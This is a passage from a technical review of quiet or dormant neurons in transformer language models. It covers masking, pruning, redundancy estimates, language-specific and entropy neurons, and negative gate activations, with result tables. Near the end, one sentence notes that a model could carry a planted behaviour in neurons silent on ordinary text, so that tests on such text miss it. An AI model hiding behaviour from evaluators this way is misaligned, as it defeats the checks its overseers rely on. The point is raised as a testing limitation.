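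Quiet neurons in current models are rarely at exactly zero. Suppose a neuron's activation stays close to −0.2 on most tokens. Masking the neuron removes the small variations around −0.2, but it also removes the constant amount the neuron added to the output. Over thousands of neurons, these losses can give later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on. Xu and colleagues call this representational drift.

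To correct it, they add a fixed vector α to the masked input x of a weight matrix W:

output = W(masked x + α)

They trained α to bring the masked model's predictions close to the full model's, without changing the original weights. The vector α is the same at every token, so Wα is a constant. The table shows the models' perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Full model | 50% masked | 50% masked, with the constant |
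|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 12.14 | 17.03 | 15.43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.75 | 8.34 | 7.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.49 | 6.00 | 5.86 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.99 | 9.75 | 9.26 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so masking raised the loss in Llama 3 8B by ln(8.34/6.75) = 0.21 nats. The constant removed about 30% of that increase, and about 64% of the corresponding increase in Qwen3 8B.

The damage that a constant correction repairs isn't evidence that the quiet activations represented anything specific, because a constant can't carry information about the current token. This damage resembles the kind that zero ablation causes and mean ablation avoids. The remaining damage may reflect lost information, although a better correction might reduce it further.

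These figures cover more than feed-forward neurons, because Xu and colleagues also masked the inputs to attention. But in Llama 3 1B, adding the constant only to the feed-forward neurons worked about as well as adding it everywhere.

### Early estimates of redundancy

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) reported in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* that 85% of the neurons in BERT and 92% of those in XLNet, another text model of the time, were redundant. They grouped neurons whose activations were correlated over about 44,000 words, kept one random neuron from each group, and trained classifiers on the neurons that were left. On average, these classifiers were as accurate as those trained on all the neurons.

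Siam and colleagues cite the 85% figure as a share of functionally redundant neurons, but it doesn't mean one could delete 85% of BERT's feed-forward neurons. Dalvi and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the 768 coordinates of each layer's output. These coordinates belong to the residual stream, so much of each layer's output is copied from the previous layer. Under a stricter grouping, about 95% of the groups contained only neurons from the same layer or neighbouring layers.

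Dalvi and colleagues also left BERT itself intact. They removed coordinates only from the classifier's input, so BERT still used all of them to compute the ones that remained. The 85% figure came from a loose setting that allowed correlations as low as about 0.3 within a group. At that level, one neuron accounts for only 9% of the variation in another. The result shows that these classification tasks need few coordinates, but it doesn't show that the others are copies.

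Actually deleting neurons gave very different results in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers deleted whole neurons from LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model with a perplexity of 5.68, using several statistics of their activations to choose which ones.

| Statistic used to choose neurons | Perplexity with 10% deleted | Perplexity with 20% deleted |
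|---|---|---|
| Mean squared activation | 16.43 | 98.13 |
| Standard deviation | 161 | 649 |
| Correlation | About 10,000 | About 70,000 |
| Mean activation | About 100,000 | About 200,000 |

The best statistic gives extra weight to large activations. A neuron with an activation of 5 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.05 and a mean square of 0.25. A neuron whose activation is always 0.1 has a mean of 0.1 and a mean square of 0.01. Ranking by the mean would delete the first neuron before the second, while ranking by the mean square would do the reverse. If Sun and colleagues averaged signed values, positive and negative activations would also have cancelled out, which may help explain why the mean did so badly.

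None of these statistics includes a neuron's output weights, so the results may underestimate how many neurons a better method could delete. Sun and colleagues also use "neuron" for any output of a weight matrix, so some of the deleted units may be outside the feed-forward blocks.

Deleting individual weights did far less damage than deleting whole neurons, so a model can have many dispensable weights without having many dispensable neurons. Sun and colleagues scored each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input. Deleting half the weights this way gave a perplexity of 7.26, which raised the loss by 0.25 nats, compared with 1.06 nats for deleting 10% of neurons by the best statistic.

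### Pruning models built for one task

A specialised model might need fewer neurons than a general one. Siam and colleagues tested this on four Qwen2.5 models for mathematics or code. They gave each neuron a score:

(average activation on the model's own task − average activation on other tasks) / standard deviation

The averages use absolute values. The other tasks were everyday conversation and answering questions about a passage. The researchers deleted the neurons with the lowest scores, taking the same share from every layer, and then trained each pruned model further on its own task. Each cell below gives accuracy after pruning and then after this training.

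| Neurons deleted | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 84.0% | 85.4% | 62.8% |
| 10% | 92.2% → 92.6% | 82.1% → 82.2% | 79.3% → 82.3% | 45.1% → 50.6% |
| 20% | 85.7% → 88.3% | 68.9% → 74.4% | 65.9% → 78.1% | 32.9% → 44.5% |
| 35% | 57.9% → 73.8% | 22.4% → 51.3% | 43.3% → 68.3% | 6.7% → 31.1% |

Deleting random neurons did more damage. When Siam and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring neurons, the models came close to failing with about 5% deleted and lost all accuracy on their task with about 10% deleted, while their answers to the other tasks stayed relatively similar. This is good evidence that some neurons matter much more for one kind of task than for another. *Configurable Foundation Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also reports specialised neurons in the feed-forward layers of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

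The experiment is weaker evidence about quiet neurons, because the score doesn't measure how quiet a neuron is. Siam and colleagues point out that a neuron that averages 0.5 on the model's own task and 0.8 on others can get the same score as one that averages 0.1 and 0.4. Recovery after further training also isn't evidence that the deleted neurons were redundant, as with the relearned concepts in DistilBERT.

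After pruning removed 30% of its neurons, the 7B mathematics model still solved 68.7% of the problems, but on 99.7% of them it repeated itself without stopping, often after giving the right answer. This is possibly because Siam and colleagues scored neurons only on the prompt text. A neuron that helps the model end its answer might hardly activate there, so the scores would not reflect its importance.

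### Damage depends on what the calibration text leaves out

Researchers decide what to remove using a sample of text called calibration data. Sun and colleagues used 128 sequences of web text, or about 262,000 tokens at LLaMA's full sequence length. In a sample of this size, a neuron that activates on one token in 100,000 has a 7% chance of never activating. A neuron specific to a language missing from the sample would look useless.

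A good score on the usual test doesn't rule out this problem. When Sun and colleagues deleted individual weights from LLaMA-7B, the amount of calibration data hardly affected perplexity, which stayed between 7.25 and 7.30 whether they used 16 sequences or 2,048. But they measured perplexity on English Wikipedia text, which can't reveal damage to other languages.

Masking with the top-p rule avoids this problem because it needs no calibration data. In LLaDA-8B, critical sparsity was about 69% on each of two Chinese tests, close to the 68% average for all tests. A model pruned on English text might not do as well, because pruning could have removed neurons it needs for Chinese.

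Siam and colleagues found direct signs of such uneven damage. Deleting the neurons that scored lowest for mathematics or code changed the models' answers to questions about passages and their replies in conversation more than deleting random neurons did. The researchers measured how similar the responses were to those of the original models, so the result doesn't show how many of the new responses were wrong.

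Even masking affects some abilities more than others. Xu and colleagues found that, with half the inputs masked and no correction, Llama 3 8B fell from 84.1% to 82.6% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. On MMLU, a four-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, it fell from 68.1% to 59.7%. Guessing gives 50% on BoolQ and 25% on MMLU, so the model lost about 4% of its advantage over guessing on BoolQ and 19% on MMLU.

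#### Small weights and hard tasks

Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, argue that pruning harms performance most on difficult tasks. In one experiment, they deleted the smallest weights of Vicuna-7B, a chat model, and tested it on MMLU. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model could lose up to 14% of its weights before accuracy fell. Without examples, which makes the task harder, accuracy fell sooner. Pruning also did more harm when the model had to answer trivia questions from memory than when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Yin and colleagues report that further training couldn't undo the damage on difficult tasks.

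Some of the pattern may come from how damage was measured. Another experiment made questions harder by offering four answers instead of two, and expressed the drop in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy. Suppose a model knows half the answers and guesses the rest, and pruning reduces the share it knows to 40%. With two choices, accuracy falls from 75% to 70%, a relative drop of 6.7%. With four choices, it falls from 62.5% to 55%, a relative drop of 12%. The relative drop is nearly twice as large with four choices, although the model has forgotten the same amount. This objection doesn't apply to the trivia questions, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

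These results are about individual weights, so they are only indirect evidence about quiet neurons. A feed-forward neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights. Deleting the smallest tenth of them slightly changes what the neuron responds to and what it adds to the output, but leaves the neuron in place. Small weights can also belong to very active neurons. The results are still a reason for caution, because parts of a model that look unimportant on easy tasks may matter on hard ones.

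### Unchanged scores can hide changes

Removing neurons can also make a model more accurate. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) deleted the neurons that most influenced a model's preferred answer, whether or not that answer was correct. They used about ten examples to rank the neurons and to choose which single layer to prune and what share of its neurons to delete. On separate test questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 82.4% on BoolQ and from 63.5% to 66.8% on MMLU. Deleting random neurons hardly changed either score.

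Ali and colleagues believe that the deleted neurons implement shortcuts that worked on the training data but don't transfer to new tasks. Deleting the neurons may instead correct a bias towards one answer, such as "yes". In either case, a neuron can have a large influence without being useful.

Accuracy can stay the same after pruning even when the deleted neurons were not redundant. If pruning corrects 3% of a model's answers and spoils another 3%, its accuracy is unchanged, but 6% of its answers depended on the deleted neurons. Comparing the probabilities that the full and pruned models give to each possible next token avoids this problem, because gains and losses both count as changes.

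Averages also hide rare effects. Suppose a neuron saves 2 nats on one token in 100,000, which means that it makes the correct token about 7.4 times as likely. Deleting it raises the average loss by

2 / 100,000 = 0.00002 nats

In a model with a perplexity of 6.75, this adds about 0.0001, which disappears when researchers round to two decimal places. A short test text may also contain none of the tokens that matter.

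If 10,000 such neurons each helped with different tokens, deleting them all would add 0.2 nats to the average loss, about as much as masking half the inputs in Llama 3 8B. Bulk removal can therefore show that a group of quiet neurons matters even when removing them one at a time has no detectable effect. But an average increase of 0.2 nats could also come from slightly worse predictions on every token. To tell the difference, researchers need to look at the loss on each token, because deleting the rare detectors would add 2 nats on 10% of tokens and nothing on the rest.

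### When other neurons compensate

Removing a neuron can hide its contribution even on the tokens where it matters. Neurons in later layers receive what earlier ones have added to the residual stream, so they can compensate when part of that input is missing.

Suppose neuron A adds 3 to the score of the correct token, and a later neuron B makes up any shortfall from 4:

B = ReLU(4 − A)

| Removed | A adds | B adds | Total |
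|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing A changes nothing, although it normally supplies three quarters of the total. A is redundant as long as B is there, but it isn't useless. Researchers could detect this by removing both neurons, or by removing A while holding B at its usual value of 1. In the second case, the total would fall from 4 to 1, which shows A's direct contribution.

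Compensation may help explain why damage often speeds up as pruning continues. In Siam and colleagues' smaller mathematics model, deleting the first 10% of neurons lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, the next 10% by 13.2 points, and the next 10% by 21.5 points. This pattern would be expected if early deletions left backups in place and later ones removed them. However, Siam and colleagues deleted the neurons least specific to mathematics first, so each step also removed neurons that were more important for the task. Deleting neurons in random order would avoid this problem, because the neurons removed at each step would be equally important on average. If accuracy still fell by more at each step, compensation would be a more likely explanation.

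## Tests of particular groups of quiet neurons

Removing many neurons at once can show that a group matters without showing what it does. Some researchers have instead selected a small group of neurons by their activity, weights or effects, and tested what the group contributes. These groups are quiet in different ways, and some may not be quiet.

### Neurons for particular languages

A neuron can be nearly silent on English text and busy on French, like the French neurons in the Pythia models. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, searched for such neurons systematically. They ran LLaMA-2 models on Wikipedia text in seven languages, with 100 million tokens per language. For each neuron, they recorded pₖ, the share of tokens in language k on which its gate was open. They then calculated how evenly the neuron's activity was spread across languages:

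qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₇)

entropy = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ

The entropy is low if the neuron is active mainly in one or two languages. A neuron whose gate is open on 60% of French tokens and 5% of tokens in each of the other six languages has an entropy of 1.23, while one equally active in all seven has an entropy of 1.95.

Dividing by the sum discards the neuron's overall level of activity. If its gate were open on only 0.6% of French tokens and 0.05% of others, the entropy would still be 1.23. Tang and colleagues therefore added a threshold, which in LLaMA-2 70B required a neuron's gate to be open on more than 51.5% of tokens in at least one language. They selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, about 23,000 out of 2.29 million.

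These neurons are quiet only in some languages. A neuron that is active on 60% of French tokens and no others would be active on 0.6% of tokens in a collection that is 1% French. The threshold also excludes neurons that are rarely active in any language, such as one that detects a single French word. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) uses a similar filter to remove neurons it describes as noisy or uninformative. These methods therefore can't show whether the neurons they exclude are useful.

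Tang and colleagues tested the selected neurons by setting their activations to zero, one language at a time. GPT-4 then graded LLaMA-2 70B's answers to open-ended questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Neurons removed | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers | Japanese answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
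| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Removing a language's neurons reduced performance in that language far more than removing random neurons did, but it often reduced performance in related languages too. For example, removing the Spanish neurons lowered the French score by 1.62 points and the Spanish score by 1.50.

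One reason is that many of the neurons are labeled with more than one language. The 23,000 neurons have about 34,500 language labels, an average of 1.5 each. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that this method counts a neuron with low entropy as language-specific even if several languages share it.

Some of the neurons may respond to a writing system rather than a language. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlap, which Tang and colleagues attribute to shared characters. When they removed the neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model answered a question in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which uses the same entropy score, concludes that models represent script more than linguistic structure.

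The language-specific neurons are concentrated in the first and last layers. The second layer of LLaMA-2 70B has about 7,000 of them, roughly a quarter of the layer's neurons, while layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each. Researchers who count quiet neurons in early layers using only English text could therefore mistake many language-specific neurons for dormant ones.

The importance of such neurons may depend on the model. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 models in six languages. It counted a unit as active in a language if removing it noticeably changed the output on text in that language. In recent models such as Qwen2.5, removing units that were active in all six languages did far more damage than removing the more specialised ones. In older models such as Qwen1.5, the two groups were about equally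 important.

This study provides little evidence about quiet neurons, however, because it defines a unit's activity by the effect of removing it. Its units are also rows and columns of any weight matrix, including those in attention, and the units it calls "exclusive" can be active in up to five of the six languages.

### Neurons with a large influence on rare tokens

If some neurons are quiet because they handle rare inputs, we might look for them among the neurons that most affect the prediction of rare tokens. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, did this in the last layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models. They replaced one neuron's activation aᵢ with its average āᵢ, which changes the final residual stream x to

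x̃ = x + (āᵢ − aᵢ)dᵢ

They scored the neuron by the average size of the resulting change in loss:

influence = average of |loss(x) − loss(x̃)|

The sample came from 25,088 tokens of web text. Liu and colleagues defined rare tokens as those below the 15th percentile of frequency, after excluding the very rarest.

When they ranked the neurons by influence, about 1% stood out at the top. Below them, influence fell as a power of rank, and then much faster for the majority of neurons. The same ranking for common tokens had no such group at the top. In an earlier study of Pythia-410M, *Emergent Specialization* (2025), Liu, Wang and Li put 1.7% of neurons in the top group and 87.4% in the part of the ranking where influence falls fastest.

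#### Are these neurons rarely active?

Liu and colleagues call the top group "rare-token neurons", but they selected these neurons by their effect and report no firing rates. A neuron can affect rare tokens and still be active all the time. Neurons that are often active also tend to score higher, because averaging over tokens shrinks effects that occur on only a few of them.

The earlier study gives indirect evidence of how often the top group's neurons fire. Within that group, the activations of different neurons had an average cosine similarity of about 0.41, but the average correlations reported for five models were at most 0.052. Cosine similarity, unlike correlation, depends on the neurons' average activations. If each neuron is either off or on at a fixed strength, independently of the others, the cosine similarity of two neurons equals the share of tokens on which each is on. A value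 of 0.41 would then mean that each is active on about 41% of tokens, which is not rare. A small constant activation could also produce this value, so the firing rates would have to be measured directly.

#### Coordinated, but not duplicates

The top neurons show some coordination. Liu and colleagues counted the independent directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in a group's activations. The count is lower when neurons vary together. In Pythia-2.8B, it was 72% of the number of neurons for the top group and 89% for a random group. In GPT-2 Large, the figures were closer, at 77% and 82%.

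The neurons are still far from copies of each other. Even a correlation of 0.052 means one neuron accounts for only about 0.3% of the variation in another. Liu and colleagues also found no dedicated route to these neurons through attention. Removing one attention head changed the neurons' activations about as little as removing a random head.

#### The long tail

The neurons with almost no influence are better candidates for redundancy. They are in the last layer, so no later layer can compensate when researchers remove them. Their low scores are therefore good evidence that each neuron alone does little on the sampled tokens.

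But the sample may be too small to contain the inputs that activate a rare detector. Liu and colleagues also excluded the rarest tokens because results for them were unstable. A detector for one of those tokens would be in the tail whether or not the model needed it.

### Neurons that change confidence

A neuron's effect may also be hard to see because the neuron doesn't favor any particular token. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. These neurons have large output weights, but the weights point in directions that barely affect the model's scores for possible next tokens. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions among the 768 dimensions of its residual stream.

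The neurons act through the final layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model calculates its scores. If a neuron adds a long vector in one of these directions, normalization shrinks the rest of the stream. This moves all the scores closer together and makes the model less confident.

For example, suppose that three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. If a neuron doubles the length of the residual stream in this way, the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The order stays the same, but the loss changes:

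| Correct token | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| The one with the highest score | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| The one with the lowest score | 4.14 | 2.41 |

The neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse and confident mistakes much less costly.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated each neuron and measured the change in loss twice, once with the normalization responding as usual and once with its scale held fixed. In GPT-2 Small, holding the scale fixed removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons but hardly changed the results for 100 random neurons. Rescaling accounts for around 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2, LLaMA-2 7B and Phi-2, but only around 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

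The researchers also showed that the model uses these neurons when a passage repeats. Models become very confident during a repeat because they can copy the next token from the first occurrence. In GPT-2 Small, capping one entropy neuron's activation at its earlier average during the repeat reduced the uncertainty of the predictions by up to 70%.

Entropy neurons are not dormant, since nothing in this study suggests that their activations are rare or small, but several common tests would make them look useless. Multiplying their output weights by the matrix that produces the token scores gives values close to zero. Tests of accuracy can also miss them because they rarely change which token scores highest. Researchers could avoid this mistake by measuring the length of the vector each neuron adds, or the change in loss when they remove the neuron.

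They also suggest another explanation for the rare-token neurons. In the example above, halving the scores changed the loss over six times as much when the correct token was the least expected one. Since rare tokens are often unexpected, a neuron that adjusts confidence in general could strongly affect them. Stolfo and colleagues also found related "token frequency neurons" in Pythia-410M. These raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, so they too could affect rare tokens without detecting any of them.

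### Small outputs from closed gates

Neurons with closed gates usually have small activations, but many gates are closed at once. In *Closed Gates Leak*, a December 2026 study, Harvey Dam and Ganesh Gopalakrishnan examined the combined effect of these activations. They started from a finding by Patrawala and colleagues (2025) that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other, because the vector one layer adds to the residual stream points, on average, slightly against the vector the previous layer added. Patrawala and colleagues suggested that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes the ones that don't fit.

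Call the previous layer's contribution v, its direction v̂, and the output of the next feed-forward block m(x), where x is the block's input. Dam and Gopalakrishnan define damping as

damping = v̂ · (m(x − v) − m(x)) / |v|

A damping of 0.3 means that the block's output along v is lower by 30% of v's length when v is present than when it is absent. The layer cancels part of v only if this reduction is larger than what the layer would add along v in its absence. In Llama-3.2-1B, the whole next layer would add 0.257 times v if v were absent. Its damping is 0.502, so with v present it adds −0.245 times v, cancelling about a quarter of it.

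#### How a closed gate produces damping

A gated neuron adds f(x · gᵢ)(x · uᵢ)dᵢ to the residual stream. Suppose f is SiLU, and uᵢ and dᵢ are the same unit vector. If the gate's input is −1, SiLU gives −0.27, so when the previous layer adds 1 to the input along uᵢ, the neuron's activation and its output along that direction both fall by 0.27. If the gate's input is 3, SiLU gives 2.86, and the same neuron would strengthen the signal.

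Each neuron weakens the input along only one direction. But in the models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied, between 62% and 83% of gates are closed at a typical token, and most neurons have input and output weights that point at least slightly in the same direction. Together, thousands of small negative activations weaken almost any vector in the input.

In ten gated models, closed neurons of this kind accounted for 71% to 140% of the damping. The share can exceed 100% because some open neurons have the opposite effect. For example, if closed neurons contribute 0.35 and the others −0.05, the total is 0.30 and the closed neurons' share is 117%.

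#### Does it depend on what the previous layer added?

If a layer removes unsuitable features, it should damp them more than other features. Dam and Gopalakrishnan replaced v with a random vector of the same length. In the six models where layers cancelled each other most, 55% to 70% of the cancellation would remain if layers damped v at the same rate as the random vector. The figure was 88% to 102% for random vectors that resembled the previous layer's usual output.

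They also divided v into parts that raised the model's loss and parts that lowered it. In seven models, the next block damped both at nearly the same rate. To check the test's sensitivity, they added an artificial mechanism that removed a quarter of the most harmful parts, and the test detected it in every model. The damping therefore mostly weakens the previous layer's output in general rather than responding to particular features.

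#### Removing the negative values

Dam and Gopalakrishnan then set the negative gate values to zero. In one experiment, they did this one block at a time, keeping the block's input unchanged. In another, they gradually reduced the values to zero while training the model on 249 million more tokens, and compared it with a model given the same training with its gates unchanged. A negative cosine in the table means neighbouring layers cancel each other.

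| Model and experiment | Damping with negative values | Damping without | Cosine with | Cosine without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, one block at a time | 0.336 | −0.010 | −0.184 | −0.029 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, one block at a time | 0.497 | −0.032 | −0.222 | 0.032 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, further training | 0.320 | −0.002 | −0.170 | 0.021 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, further training | 0.438 | −0.079 | −0.181 | 0.148 |

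The damping disappeared in every case, and further training didn't restore it. When the researchers instead limited the open gates of Qwen2.5-0.5B until its loss rose by the same amount, the layers still cancelled each other, so the model's worse performance alone doesn't explain why the damping disappeared.

### Is the damping useful?

Removing the negative gate values from existing models raised the loss by 0.165 nats in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.341 nats in Llama-3.2-1B, even after further training to help the models adjust. Neurons with negative gate values are therefore not redundant as a group, although most of them contribute very little at any given token.

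But a model may depend on something, such as a hidden bias from a unit stuck at a constant value, only because its other parts developed around it. To find out whether a model needs negative gate values, Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained small models from scratch with and without them. After 5.71 billion tokens, the models without them were about 0.03 nats worse. After 8.70 billion tokens, they came within 0.007 nats of the ordinary models, while damping the previous layer's output only 18% to 37% as strongly as the ordinary models did.

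A model can reach nearly the same loss with much less damping, but in this experiment it took 52% more training data. The negative values may make learning more efficient, though not necessarily through damping. Removing the negative side of SiLU also removes its gradient, so a neuron can't learn from tokens that close its gate, just as with ReLU gates. Researchers could separate the two effects by setting the negative values to zero in the forward pass but keeping their gradients during training.

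The result also may not hold for larger models. The experiment used one training recipe and models with 16 layers of width 384. With two other recipes, the ordinary models showed no cancellation between layers. In Luo and colleagues' larger models, versions with ReLU and SiLU gates performed about equally well on the same amount of data, which suggests that any advantage of negative values is small or depends on the recipe.

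The damping doesn't fit neatly under either redundant neurons or useful features. It weakens almost any vector, so it doesn't represent a particular property of the input. Evidence that small activations matter is therefore not enough to show that they carry features.

### Negative values that help with grammar

Some negative values seem to have a more specific role. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* examined neurons whose inputs to the activation function have a distribution far from a bell curve. The researchers selected the 1% of neurons in each layer with the most unusual distributions and set only their negative inputs to zero.

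In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, the change sharply reduced the model's ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Making the same change to a random 1% of neurons had little effect.

Damage to grammar could simply reflect general damage to the model. As a control, the researchers changed enough of the least unusual neurons to raise perplexity by the same amount, which took 20% to 50% of each layer. Grammar then remained largely intact, but other abilities suffered more. Across eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and comprehension in Llama, changing these neurons raised the error rate by about 11 percentage points, while changing the unusual ones raised it by about 4.

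A negative input can carry information because its size affects the output. One neuron in Pythia-1.4B separates the words "for" and "the" in this way, giving them clearly different values even though their vectors are similar.

These neurons are weakly active when their inputs are negative but can be strongly active at other times. The study therefore shows that small activations can carry specific information, but not that neurons with small activations on all text do. It is also compatible with the finding that damping is mostly general, because negative values can help process grammar in a small minority of neurons while the rest have an effect that hardly depends on content.

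### What these cases can prove

Language-specific neurons are the strongest evidence that apparently dormant neurons can be useful, because they are quiet on some text but clearly needed on other text. The work on closed gates shows that many small activations can have a large combined effect. The rare-token and entropy neurons also have clear effects, but without data on how often they fire, we can't count them as examples of useful dormant neurons.

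None of these studies tested neurons that are silent on nearly all text in every language. A model could even carry a planted behavior in neurons that are silent on ordinary text, and tests on such text would miss it.

We also can't tell from these studies what share of quiet neurons are useful. The 1% of neurons selected by Tang and colleagues and in the study of grammar is a chosen cut-off, not an estimate. Both studies also looked for the neurons most likely to have the function being tested. An estimate would require testing a random sample of quiet neurons, each on inputs that activate it.
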